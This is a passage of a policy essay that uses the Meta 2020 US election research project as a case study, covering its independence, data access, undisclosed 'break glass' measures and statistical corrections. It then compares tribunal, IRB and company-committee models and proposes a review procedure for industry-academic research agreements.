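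The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plans, which the teams preregistered, and over the text of each paper. Meta could not block any result, but it could refuse anything it thought would endanger users' privacy or break a legal obligation. It also refused to let the academics invent and test new features. Iyer describes the company as closely involved in shaping the research questions, methods and designs.

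The project had ordinary ethics review. The institutional review board of NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, approved it, and participants in the experiments gave informed consent. The researchers also considered whether the experiments could change the election, and concluded that the samples were far too small for that.

### The experiments and their results

Two of the experiments changed Facebook's news feed. One, which also ran on Instagram, replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed that showed the newest posts first. The other removed reshared posts and drew on a pool of 193,880 users who had consented, out of 14.6 million who saw the invitation. Both experiments changed what people saw without detectably changing how polarised they were.

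The table shows four more experiments. The participant numbers include the control groups.

| What changed | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook showed about a third less from politically like-minded sources for three months | 23,377 | No measurable effect on eight political attitudes |
| People left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Less political participation, mostly online, and no significant effect on polarisation |
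| Political advertisements disappeared for six weeks | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout |
| Posts from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods disappeared for three months | Nearly 16,000 | No measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes |

The results come, in order, from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) and *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026).

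Some findings were less favourable to Meta. People who left Facebook knew less about the news but may have become better at recognising false stories. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. Both effects are small, but Meta has an interest in denying that its platforms harm users' emotional state.

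### Independence

Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. He also found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*, a press summary from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future projects. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reports the same warning from people involved in the project.

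Wagner's objection is mainly about what the academics could not find out for themselves. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team asked for network data, which shows who was connected to whom on the platform, and Meta refused. After the journal Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, but either way the academics lost an analysis they wanted because they didn't know what Meta had.

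Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. This order made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. The academics agreed, but as a result, reassuring findings came out first.

The dispute about control continued into 2025. Other researchers had written that the project gave industry partners control over the coding of variables. Two of the project's academics rejected this in a letter to the journal PNAS, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings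 hard to replicate. Both sides have a point, because the academics decided how to use each variable, but some variables came from Meta. In the study of like-minded sources, for example, Meta's software had predicted whether each user was liberal or conservative.

A reviewer should find that the project was independent of Meta in its analysis plans, wording and right to publish, but relied on Meta for its data and part of its design. This reliance is a reason to ask for an outside check on the data, but not to distrust the academics.

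### Fair access

The answer to the second question is clearly no. The leaders could recruit only people who had worked with Social Science One, and that group was close to Meta. According to the declarations in the deactivation study, nine of its academic authors, including both leaders, had previously received grants, consulting work, fees or other benefits from Meta, or owned its shares.

Wagner says that the team included longtime critics of Meta, some of whom joined to learn how to design better rules on access to data. Other researchers can apply to an archive for data from the deactivation study, either to study elections or to check the study's results.

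Refusing Meta's money protected the academics' reputation but made the project less open to other researchers. The academics needed their own institutions' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm, which Wagner pointed out many experts elsewhere could not afford. A rule against company money can therefore favour rich universities unless another funder covers these costs.

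### Skewed resources and the temporary measures

In the chronological feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, the comparison group used Facebook's ordinary algorithm. But that algorithm changed during the experiment, when Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to limit harmful content around the election. The published paper did not mention them. A congressional committee received the full list, but the public has seen descriptions of only 12, in a leaked memo discussed in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Some of these measures showed a post to fewer people when Meta's software calculated a higher probability that it contained hate speech or incitement.

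This matters because the paper reported that the algorithm showed users 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. The critique *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. It concluded that the temporary measures might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

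A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm reduced untrustworthy content by about 32% instead of 41%. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content throughout, so the algorithm's average was 59. Suppose also that the algorithm's figure was normal for the 40 days before the election, then 24% lower for the remaining 51 days. The average would be about 87% of the normal figure, so the normal figure would be 59 ÷ 0.87, or about 68, compared with 100 for the chronological feed.

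That correction is substantial, but it doesn't reverse the result. The dates are also uncertain. Another paper from the project, which Iyer summarises, found that views of widely shared misinformation had already fallen almost to zero in the two weeks before the election.

The original paper partly answers this criticism by warning that the results might have been different if the comparison had used another ranking system. But a reader could not have learned from this warning that the system had changed during the experiment. The academics may not have known enough to mention the change in their plan, since companies do not preregister changes to their algorithms. A reviewer should treat the omission as serious even if nobody intended to mislead, because Meta controlled the comparison group and knew what changes it was making to it.

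The experiment on untrustworthy sources has a related problem. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) argues in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the study therefore measured exposure only to sources that had been caught. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but nobody knows how much misleading content the checkers missed. Removing them changed only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, at a time when Meta was already cleaning up the platform more than usual.

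All the experiments lasted three months or less. Wagner thought a reduction in polarisation was probably hardest to find during an election, because people hear about politics everywhere then. The researchers discussed such limits openly, but they could not have disclosed the effects of measures whose details only Meta knew. The project fails the third question mainly because of those measures.

### The Trump vote and the correction for multiple tests

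The way the deactivation study scored votes also affected how people understood its results. Allcott and colleagues counted each participant as 1 for a vote for Donald Trump, −1 for a vote for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026. This would happen if 13 in every 1,000 participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 26 in every 1,000 abstained instead of voting for Trump. Allcott and colleagues describe these as shares of Trump voters, but the arithmetic works only for shares of all participants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the result a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump, which is convenient but loose.

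The p-value was 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, so some of the 16 results could have looked significant by chance. They therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they counted as significant.

The simplest version of this correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For a result with p-value *p* and rank *k* among *m* tests, the corrected value is roughly

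*q* = *p* × *m* / *k*

The Trump result ranked third, behind the effects on political participation for Facebook and Instagram, so its corrected value was about 0.015 × 16 / 3 = 0.08. The researchers used a slightly more powerful version of the correction and got 0.076. They had committed in advance to a limit of 0.05, so they did not count the effect as significant.

The answer depends on which tests they corrected together. The table applies the simple formula to some alternatives.

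| Tests corrected together | Corrected value | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| The Trump result alone | 0.015 | Yes |
| Turnout and the Trump result, Facebook only | 0.03 | Yes |
| All eight Facebook outcomes | 0.06 | No |
| All 16 outcomes | 0.08 | No |

The rule was preregistered, so nobody chose among these after seeing the results. The researchers applied the same kind of rule when the result pointed the other way. In the advertising experiment, removing advertisements that campaigns had aimed at particular users appeared to increase Trump's net vote by 0.027. The p-value was even smaller, at 0.0069, but the corrected value was 0.158, because that study tested more outcomes and few of them showed any effect. Allcott and colleagues gave other reasons to think this was chance, including that removing all political advertisements had no such effect.

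The deactivation study's result is also open to doubt. Leaving Facebook hardly changed people's opinion of Trump, and the researchers calculated that such a small change would normally lower his net vote by only about 0.008.

The correction was therefore reasonable, but missing the significance threshold does not show that there was no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.046 to a fall of 0.005, and the paper said that an effect of the estimated size could matter in a close election.

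Summaries of the results gave readers different impressions. Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) said in its headline that these people "may have been less likely to vote for Trump". Tucker's research centre summarised Allcott and colleagues as finding "little or no effect" on people's political views, and did not mention the vote in that sentence. Although a reviewer in 2020 could not have settled which summary was better, they could have asked the team to say in advance how large an effect on votes would matter, and to report whether the data ruled out an effect that large.

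### Corporate advantage

When the first four papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". Affective polarisation means dislike of people who support the other party. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers and the wider research. He also noted that serious critics do not blame social media alone, which was the claim Clegg was rejecting.

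Some of the academics objected too, as did Science, which had published three of the four papers. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but it waited after Stroud and Tucker protested strongly. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger counted 18 uses of the word "independent" in Meta's press release. Meta evidently valued the academics' independence as publicity, which is a good reason to be careful about how the company uses it.

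Meta had a legitimate interest in showing that some accusations against it were exaggerated. The papers disclosed the funding, and the academics were free to contradict Clegg. But lawmakers in several countries were considering new rules for platforms at the time, and much news coverage suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Meta's advantage also depended partly on readers not knowing about the temporary measures. If the paper had explained them, its result about untrustworthy content would have been a weaker defence of the algorithm.

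A reviewer should therefore find a real risk that the results will mislead regulators. Experiments lasting a few months cannot show how years of social media use affect a country, however carefully the academics run them. As far as Wagner's account shows, the agreement did not require Meta to mention this limitation when it used the results.

### Academic freedom

The project does best on the fifth question. Meta could not stop a paper or change its conclusions, and its executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. The academics kept Meta's public relations staff out of their discussions. They also disagreed with the company in public while at least 13 papers were still unfinished, which suggests they were not afraid of losing its cooperation.

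The outside researchers were still under some pressure. They needed Meta's staff to finish those papers, and the work took years that they could have spent on other research. The order of publication also affected careers. An assistant professor led the large study of Facebook's whole information system and needed it for a tenure application, but the team gave priority to experiments whose lead authors were mostly more senior. Meta had recommended that order but could not impose it.

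These problems are modest compared with a company veto. A reviewer should find that the project protected academic freedom well for the people inside it. Excluding outside researchers was a problem of fair access, which better publication rights for the team could not have fixed.

### Conditions for approval in 2020

A reviewer could have approved the project on these conditions:

- Meta keeps a dated log of changes to the feed and shows it in confidence to an outside expert. Each paper describes any changes that could affect its results.
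- A statistician with no ties to Meta works with the individual data in a secure environment and repeats the main analyses.
- Meta lists the relevant data it holds, and the papers report which requests it refused.
- Some places on the team go to applicants from an open call, with costs covered by a fund that Meta does not control.
- The academics alone decide the order of the papers.
- Meta does not comment on the findings before publication, and any later statement includes the main limits given in the papers.

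The log would have been the most useful of these. Meta would only have had to let the researchers explain afterwards what their comparison group had experienced. It could still have used its emergency measures and kept them secret before the election from people trying to evade them.

The researchers had little time, because the collaboration began in the spring of 2020 and the election was that November. They registered the plan for the deactivation study on 22 September, the day before Meta began closing accounts. A review that took several months would have stopped the research by delaying it. But only the log had to start at the same time as the experiments. The outside statistician could have started later, and if there was no time for an open call before the election, the leaders could have held one afterwards to choose researchers for the later papers.

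### What a refusal would have cost

Academics could have done some of this research without Meta. An earlier team had recruited 2,897 people for an experiment on leaving Facebook. In 2025, researchers published an experiment in *Science* that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) considers this experiment some of the clearest evidence that algorithms affect polarisation. Because the researchers could change the feed without a platform's help, a company's permission is less essential than it seemed in 2020.

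But an extension cannot show what 231 million Facebook accounts saw. In Meta's data, most users rarely saw content from untrustworthy sources, and about 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of it, according to UTS. A small independent sample could easily miss the most exposed people. The larger samples also let researchers detect the small effects on mood and rule out large short-term effects on many political attitudes.

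No one could simply rerun the experiments later. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025, and the study on untrustworthy sources acknowledges that its intervention is no longer possible in the United States. If a reviewer had refused the project in 2020, Meta could still have run similar experiments alone and kept the results private.

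## Who should carry out the review, and with what powers

An ethics board approved the Facebook election studies, but its job was to protect the participants, so someone else would have had to demand a log of changes to the feed. Kirkham doubts that a university's own board could take on this kind of work, because the university might put improper pressure on it. A university that hopes for a company's next grant would have a motive to apply such pressure.

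Kirkham gives no examples of such pressure, but American boards have weak defences against it. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Of the members with conflicts of interest, 25% had voted on a study in which they had one. Federal rules forbid this, but they do not require a board to do anything when the conflict is the university's own business interest in a study.

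Kirkham would ideally have an independent administrative tribunal carry out the review. This is a specialist body that works much like a court, and he compares it to the tribunals that decide freedom of information cases. He doesn't describe the procedure, but the UK's system, which he has used himself, is the obvious model.

### How the UK settles freedom of information disputes

Suppose a resident asks a city council for its contract with a software company, and the council wants to keep the contract secret. The dispute can go through five stages:

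1. Request. The council has 20 working days to answer. The regulator has missed this deadline too, as it had to rule in *Information Commissioner (Local Government (Other))*, a 2015 decision about its own office.
2. Internal review. If the council refuses, the resident can ask it to reconsider. This usually takes up to another 20 working days, according to the ICO's *What to do if you are dissatisfied with the response*.
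3. Complaint. The resident can then go to the regulator. This was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over with the same powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains. A case officer usually reads the contract, and the council normally has ten working days to justify keeping it secret.
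4. Decision. Many complaints end in a compromise, and the ICO issued binding decisions in about a third of valid cases. It published them, but could put sensitive reasoning in a confidential annex that only the public body saw. If the council does not comply within 35 days, the regulator can go to court.
5. Appeal. Under *Part V Appeals* of the Freedom of Information Act, either side can appeal to a tribunal. They have 28 days to do so. The tribunal hears both sides and may read the contract too, according to the government guide *Information rights*. A further appeal can go to a higher tribunal.

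The ICO's *How we deal with complaints* is the main source for the details of the third and fourth stages. It also says that if a public body will not cooperate, the regulator can formally demand information, and a court may treat a refusal as contempt.

### The same stages for research

| Stage | Freedom of information | Special review |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A resident asks for a document | Academics submit a project and its contract |
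| Refusal | The public body withholds the document | The company insists on a restriction, such as a veto or missing data |
| Second look | The public body reviews its refusal | The university and company try to renegotiate |
| Complaint and decision | A case officer reads the document, and the regulator rules | A case officer reads the contract, and the review body rules |
| Appeal | A tribunal hears both sides | A tribunal hears the researchers, the company and any objector |

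Two features are worth copying. An outsider can read the secret document, and whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. A company could therefore show its contract to a case officer but not to competitors, and would have to explain why it needed each restriction.

But a tribunal could not do the job alone. In the UK system, the tribunal hears only disputes that the public body and the regulator have failed to settle, so a research tribunal would need case officers to make the first decisions.

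The British timetable would also be much too slow. The first two stages can take eight weeks, and the ICO aimed to resolve most complaints within six months. At that pace, the 2020 election studies might not have had a decision by election day.

A freedom of information case has two opposing sides, but academics and a company usually both want their project approved. Unless someone argues against the project, a tribunal will hear only reasons to approve it. The review body could give one of its staff that task, and it could let other researchers object, for example if the company had refused them the same data.

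### Kirkham's two warnings

Kirkham warns that some tribunals are biased towards political interests. He cites *Unjust by Design*, a book about Canada by Ron Ellis, who had worked in tribunals for many years. Administrative Law Matters' *An Appreciation of Dr S Ronald Ellis QC* quotes Ellis's description of Canadian tribunals as "apparently independent but in fact dependent" and adds that Canadian courts have repeatedly refused to give their independence constitutional protection. A government that controls appointments and budgets can influence a tribunal without discussing a case with it.

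Ministers should not be able to choose or remove the reviewers of a particular project, and reviewers should serve a single fixed term so that they need not please anyone to be reappointed. These protections would matter a great deal for research on elections or misinformation. Keeping the expected findings out of the review would also help, and would answer much of the censorship objection.

He also warns, partly from his own experience, that tribunals may not understand information technology. Computer Weekly reported on a case in which he argued that public bodies exaggerate how long it takes to search their databases, which gives them grounds to refuse requests. The ICO had said that it lacked the expertise to search an Excel spreadsheet. In the Upper Tribunal case *Reuben Kirkham v Information Commissioner (Section 12 of FOIA)* (2018), he explained to the judge how a university could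 have searched its staff's emails with free software.

Kirkham wanted the information, so he was not a neutral critic, but the problem is real. A company might tell reviewers that it cannot log changes to its algorithm or sort posts into categories. Reviewers who don't know how such systems work would have to take the company's word for it.

Under the UK Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction*, a judge usually decides information cases with one or two members who have substantial experience of data protection or freedom of information, but none of them has to know anything about computing. A research tribunal should have at least one member who has run large data systems or experiments. Many specialists will have company ties, so the tribunal may have to recruit from neighbouring fields such as medical statistics.

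### University boards and company committees

A university could add the five questions to its existing board's work. The board already has members, meetings and the power to stop a study by the university's staff. But its members would be judging contracts that their own employer wanted to sign. Most boards are also slow. A 2019 study cited by GAO found that university boards took an average of about 44 days to approve research that needed full review.

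A company committee would know far more about the product. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) proposed such committees as a thought experiment. The government or industry would first commission a statement of ethical principles for research on consumers. Every company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as lawyers and engineers. The committee could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers. It would look harder at others, such as a test of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund.

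Calo thought that full academic review would not suit companies, which have to move fast and protect trade secrets. To encourage companies to set up review boards, he suggested that a sufficiently robust and open board might earn a company a safe harbour, or some protection from action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. He admitted that companies would have many opportunities to game the system. The boards he proposed would also concentrate on consumers, so they could miss harm to competitors or to people who do not use the product.

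Adding outsiders helps only if the company listens to them. Kaye's *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway* describes an ethics board that Google closed in 2019, about a week after creating it. Hundreds of employees had objected to one of its members. The board would have met four times a year and had little authority. Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police cameras, did better at first. It published its board's operating principles and the names of its members, and after the board's first recommendation it trained its AI developers to recognise bias. But Axon could still ignore the board's advice.

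### Commercial review boards

Some IRBs belong to no university or hospital and charge fees for their reviews. According to GAO, such independent boards reviewed 25% of American research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, though the pandemic may have raised the later figure by disrupting hospitals and universities. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021.

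Independent boards are fast. In GAO's small sample, two of them took about three weeks to give final approval, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards attached to institutions. Too few boards answered to give a reliable average, but the difference is plausible because independent boards often pay their members and meet at least weekly.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might make boards owned by private equity less attentive to harm. The independent boards in GAO's sample had some protections, and five of the six barred their business staff from serving as reviewers. Still, a board that refuses too many projects may lose clients to a more lenient one.

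An undercover test showed how much review boards can differ. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that GAO investigators had invented a surgical device, a company and a researcher, and asked three independent boards to approve a trial. One board unanimously approved the trial and called the device "probably very safe". An employee of the second called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

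The investigators also set up a fake review board that advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The fake board could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

If companies can choose their reviewer, even a few careless boards can do a lot of damage. Suppose each board has a one in three chance of approving a bad project. A company that must accept the first board's decision will get the project approved 33% of the time. If it can try three boards and their decisions are independent, the chance of approval rises to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Commercial reviewers could still be useful for their speed, but someone other than the company should assign them to projects, and they should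 earn the same fee whatever they decide.

### Funders, journals and regulators

Funders and journals already control grants and publication, which researchers want. Stanford's review is quick and effective because the funder withholds the grant until the review is finished. A journal can require review from company employees who need no grant, but only after the study is over, and its editors may have company ties of their own. A public regulator is the only candidate that could compel a company to act, but it needs a law, a budget and protection from politicians.

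| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened university board | Weak if the university wants the money | Good on participants, less so on contracts | Often six weeks or more | Can stop the university's own staff |
| Company committee, including Calo's boards | Weak | Best knowledge of the product | Fast | Whatever the company allows |
| Commercial IRB | Separate from the university, but needs clients | Mostly medical | About three weeks | Can refuse, but the client may go elsewhere |
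| Funder | Good, unless the company is the funder | Can recruit a panel | One to two weeks at Stanford | Can withhold money |
| Journal | Depends on the editors' ties | Good on methods | Too late to change the study | Can reject a paper or add a warning |
| Public regulator with a tribunal | Good if ministers cannot interfere | Has to hire it | Months in the UK | Can issue legal orders |

No single body would do every part of the review well, so a sensible arrangement would combine a small public body that makes the first decisions, a tribunal that hears appeals, and funders, universities and journals that agree to act on the results. The funders and journals in a field could set up the small public body by agreement, without waiting for a law.

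### The Future of Privacy Forum's committee

A voluntary version of this has already had trouble establishing a role. The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that had welcomed Facebook's account of its internal review, held a workshop in December 2015 on reviewing research that uses big data. Garfinkel's criticism of voluntary review came out of the same project. When the forum began a two-year effort in 2019 to define what an ethics review for companies should require, it had not yet decided whether the reviewers should be inside or outside the company.

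The Future of Privacy Forum chose outsiders to review projects in which companies shared data with academics. Its *FPF Receives Grant To Design Ethical Review Process* announced money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, for an on-demand review board. The forum expected companies to worry about bad publicity. It also thought that a university IRB's decisions, which cannot be appealed, would be hard to reproduce in a company.

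The result was the Ethical Data Use Committee, which the Future of Privacy Forum described in *FPF Ethical Data Use Committee will Support Research* as "ethics review as a service". Its members would come from several fields, including ethics, law and technology. Its remit was wider than an IRB's because it would consider harm to groups and society as well as to individuals, but it could only make recommendations. When the forum announced the launch, it was still looking for the first companies and researchers to test the service, and it offered them free, confidential reviews in return for feedback.

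The committee does not appear to have published any reviews since. If it has advised companies in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed anything. Its design gave companies little reason to use it, because a company that skipped the review lost no money, data or publications.

The forum's other work may be more useful. It published sample contract language for sharing data with academics. Future of Privacy Forum's *Supporting Responsible Research and Data Protection* describes best practices that favour academic freedom over tight company control. A group of more than two dozen companies and organisations drew up these practices. A review body could use both documents to start drafting a standard contract.

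### A workable procedure

Suppose a university team wants to study whether a video app's autoplay feature keeps teenagers awake. The company will supply viewing records and pay for two researchers. The team would first check whether the project needs review. This project does because the team has negotiated an agreement with a company for money and private data. An agreement for special access to a platform or an unreleased AI model would also require review. Researchers who only buy an ordinary subscription or collect public posts would declare that they have no agreement and start at once.

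The team then sends in one file, with a document or two for each of the five questions:

- Independence: the contract, any side agreements, and the researchers' recent ties to the company.
- Fair access: a short account of how the company chose the team, and whether it turned anyone else away.
- Skewed resources: a list of the relevant data the company holds, the data it will supply, and the requests it has refused.
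- Corporate advantage: the company's written plans for using the results in products, advertising or lobbying.
- Academic freedom: the terms on publication, criticism, early termination and students' theses.

Staff have five working days to check that the file is complete. If the contract follows the standard wording and they find no other problem in the file, they approve the project immediately. Otherwise, two reviewers have 20 working days to decide, about a week longer than the two independent boards in GAO's sample took. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the project can begin, unless the team or company has hidden a side agreement.

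There are four possible outcomes, and each needs something to back it up.

| Outcome | When reviewers would use it | Main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The terms are sound | Data: the university signs the data agreement and work begins |
| Conditions | The team or company can fix the problem | Money: the university releases the funds in stages as they fix it |
| Published warning | A problem remains, but the study is still worth doing | Publication: journals print the warning with the paper |
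| Refusal | The company insists on controlling the conclusions | Law: the regulator forbids the agreement, and a court can enforce the order |

In the autoplay study, the reviewers might find that the contract lets the company "approve" the final paper. They would require the company to give up this right and keep only a 30-day period to remove defined secrets. They would also require it to pay the university the full grant at the start, so that it could not cut off the money over an early result. If the company insisted on approving the paper, the reviewers would refuse the project.

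The reviewers might also learn that the company will not say which videos the teenagers watched. If the company has a good privacy reason, they could let the study go ahead with a warning in the abstract that the researchers could not separate the effect of autoplay from that of the videos.

Control over data is the weakest of the four levers, because the company owns the data and may not care whether the study happens. It is stronger where the law gives researchers a right to data, as Article 40 does in Europe. Until a law backs refusals, enforcement would depend on universities declining to sign the contract and journals declining the paper. A researcher could get around this by finding a university and a journal outside the scheme.

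The team, the company or an outside objector could appeal within ten working days. A tribunal of a judge and two specialists would then have 20 working days to decide. If every stage took the maximum time, the whole process would last 55 working days, or 11 weeks. An objector's appeal should not stop the project unless the tribunal orders a halt, because otherwise a rival could delay a study just by appealing.

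The review body would publish every decision with its reasons, and put trade secrets in a confidential annex, as the ICO did. It could delay publication until data collection had finished if participants might behave differently after reading the decision.

### Research that companies never publish

None of this would apply to a study that a company pays for, runs on its own users and keeps private. Such a study involves no university, outside funder or journal, so only the law can require a review.

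In April 2019 two American senators proposed such a law, the DETOUR Act, which would have covered online services with at least 100 million users. According to Kaye, it would have required users' informed consent before a company sorted them into groups for behavioural or psychological studies. Each company would also have needed an IRB with the power to approve, change or reject the research. The bill does not appear to have passed. It would have given review boards inside companies the legal power that Calo's lacked, but the companies would still have set up the boards.

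A less burdensome law could require the largest companies to keep a dated record of experiments on sensitive topics, such as mood, health, children and voting, including the results and the company's response. A regulator would inspect a sample in confidence, and could demand documents as the UK regulator can. The record should also cover changes made for everyone without a test, because otherwise companies could avoid the duty by not testing. Companies that also let outsiders review their plans could receive Calo's safe harbour as a reward.

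Inspection would usually come after the experiment, so it would not prevent the first harm. But it would make it harder for a company that found a danger to end the study and tell nobody.

### Practical objections

Any new review takes money and time. Suppose a country has 2,000 projects a year with company agreements, and three quarters use the standard contract and take an hour each to check. The other 500 each need two reviewers for two days. Together, the reviews would take about 2,200 working days a year, or ten full-time staff. These numbers are guesses, but they show that most of the saving comes from the standard contract. The largest companies could pay for the staff through an annual levy based on their size, rather than a fee for each review, which would give the reviewers a reason to attract customers.

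Universities' conflict-of-interest offices often know about a researcher's shares and consulting fees, and the review body should use their findings instead of asking for the same forms again. But a researcher's personal finances reveal little about missing data or a company's veto. Some institutions in GAO's sample also tracked their own financial ties, and could send a study to an outside IRB if they had a conflict. Special review would make that the normal practice for company agreements.

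The most serious practical objection is that companies might stop working with academics or publish less. Some probably would, especially if their competitors faced no similar rules. The published warning is partly meant to limit this loss, since it lets a useful study go ahead on imperfect terms. Companies also have a reason to keep working with academics, who give research an independence that companies cannot provide alone. Meta advertised this independence in its election research. *Beyond the law a common rule for data research*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that ethical misgivings could themselves reduce collaboration and keep research inside companies, so a trusted review might open some of that research to outsiders. But nobody has tested this, and without a law on unpublished research, a company could still avoid scrutiny by keeping its results private.

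Finally, the companies might capture the reviewers. Experts in a small field may hope for jobs at the companies they review, and a regulator can become timid without being corrupt. In *Reset the ICO*, Open Rights Group complains that the ICO took "regulatory action" on only one of 25,582 complaints in 2024, though this figure comes from a critic and covers data protection, not freedom of information. The government has also ordered an independent review of the new Information Commission's culture, accountability and governance, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026). Kirkham's preferred model would therefore need supervision too.

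It would help if reviewers served fixed terms, published their decisions, and could not work for a reviewed company for some years afterwards. Someone should also check whether the reviews work, which American officials have never managed to do for IRBs. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect them at least every five years. GAO also reports that officials had discussed ways to measure whether boards protect people but had not adopted any new ones.

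GAO suggested, among other methods, testing boards with mock research plans. This would suit special review well, because a bad contract is easy to fake. Every year an outside auditor could submit a few invented projects, some with a veto hidden in a side agreement or an important field missing from the data, and publish how many of the flawed ones the reviewers caught.
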